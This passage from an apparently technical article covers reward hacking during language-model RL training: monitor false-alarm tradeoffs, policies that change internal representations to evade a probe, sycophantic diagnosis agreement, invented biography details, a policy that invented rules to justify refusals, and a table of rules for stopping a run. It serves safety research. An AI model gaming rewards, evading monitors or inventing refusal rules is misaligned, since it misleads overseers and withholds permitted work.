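The policy solved about 35% of problems honestly when exploitation took off, so the monitor's detection rate had to exceed its false-alarm rate by more than 0.65. For a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the difference is 0.8, and the average reward is 0.8 for exploiting and 1.25 for trying honestly. At 70%, the difference is only 0.4, and exploiting earns 1.4 against 0.65. Average rewards don't fully determine the outcome, since a policy may not find the exploit soon enough to benefit from it. But the inequality shows why false alarms do the most harm on hard problems, where honest attempts rarely earn anything. It is also consistent with the runs that had no monitor, all of which ended in exploitation on the hardest set of problems, but only 60% on the easiest.

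Increasing the penalty relaxes the condition but strengthens the incentive for the policy to evade the monitor. When a penalty that increased with the monitor's score was doubled, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only incorrect answers. Light penalties had no effect.

Discarding flagged answers makes false alarms less harmful, because a wrongly flagged honest answer is left out of the update instead of counting against the policy. But exploits that the monitor misses still earn their full reward, and the ones it catches bring no penalty. With the probe, discarding stopped the policy from changing its internal representations to avoid detection, though some runs still learned exploits that the probe had missed from the start. Discarding brought no benefit with the judge.

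Wong and colleagues then tried improved monitors on two writing tasks. They lowered the flagging threshold to catch more exploits, accepting more false alarms, and replaced some hard prompts with easier ones. They also used a stronger judge or, when the monitor was a probe, discarded flagged answers instead of penalizing them.

In the first task, the reward gave half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, much as a judge biased towards agreement might. The improved monitors cut such answers by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of training without the loophole, and performance fell by at most 1.2 points. In the second task, the policy wrote biographies and earned reward for invented details. The improved judge cut invention by 86 points, while the improved probe cut it by only 9. The probe caught about 30% of the inventions that arose as the policy trained, although it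 had caught 68% of the exploits in its own training data. All of these results come from one small model.

### When to stop a run

None of these studies tested a complete stopping rule. The rule below combines their results, and its thresholds are only starting points. It assumes the developer checks the policy every 25 steps on the same 300 held-out prompts. The checks are frequent because an exploit can spread quickly once it takes hold, as it did in most of the CHERRL runs.

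| Reading | Action | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| A person or script finds more failures on the load-bearing criterion than chance would explain | Halt | The answers that newly fail |
| The judge's reward rises for three checks while the panel's is flat or falling | Halt | Criteria that the judge has started to credit and the panel rejects |
| The self-internalization gap has not improved for 100 steps | Pause | The panel's reward at the best and latest checkpoints |
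| An auditing agent or stress test reports a spreading habit | Pause, and halt if a person confirms it | Whether answers with the habit are worse than answers without it |
| Almost every answer gets the top grade, or answers suddenly become very short | Halt | The raw verdicts and the script that reads them |

The first reading takes priority because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. With 300 prompts and a failure rate near 50%, two checkpoints can differ by about 8 percentage points by chance, so a 3-point drop is a reason to collect more answers rather than halt training. The third and fourth readings justify only a pause, because the gap can level off when the policy has learned what it can, and the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown.

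After any halt, the developer should first check that the verifier still works as intended. A changed judge model or a rise in unreadable verdicts can produce several of these readings without any exploitation, and either takes minutes to rule out. The next step is to read a few dozen of the highest-graded recent answers next to answers to the same prompts from an earlier checkpoint. Reading answers exposed the policy that invented rules to justify its refusals.

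The judge needs repair if the panel rejects what it credited, and the rubric needs repair if the panel agrees with the judge but the answers are still bad. Training should then resume from the checkpoint that did best on the independent check, not the latest one. The latest policy has already learned the exploit and would produce it so often that any weakness left after the repair would be rewarded immediately.
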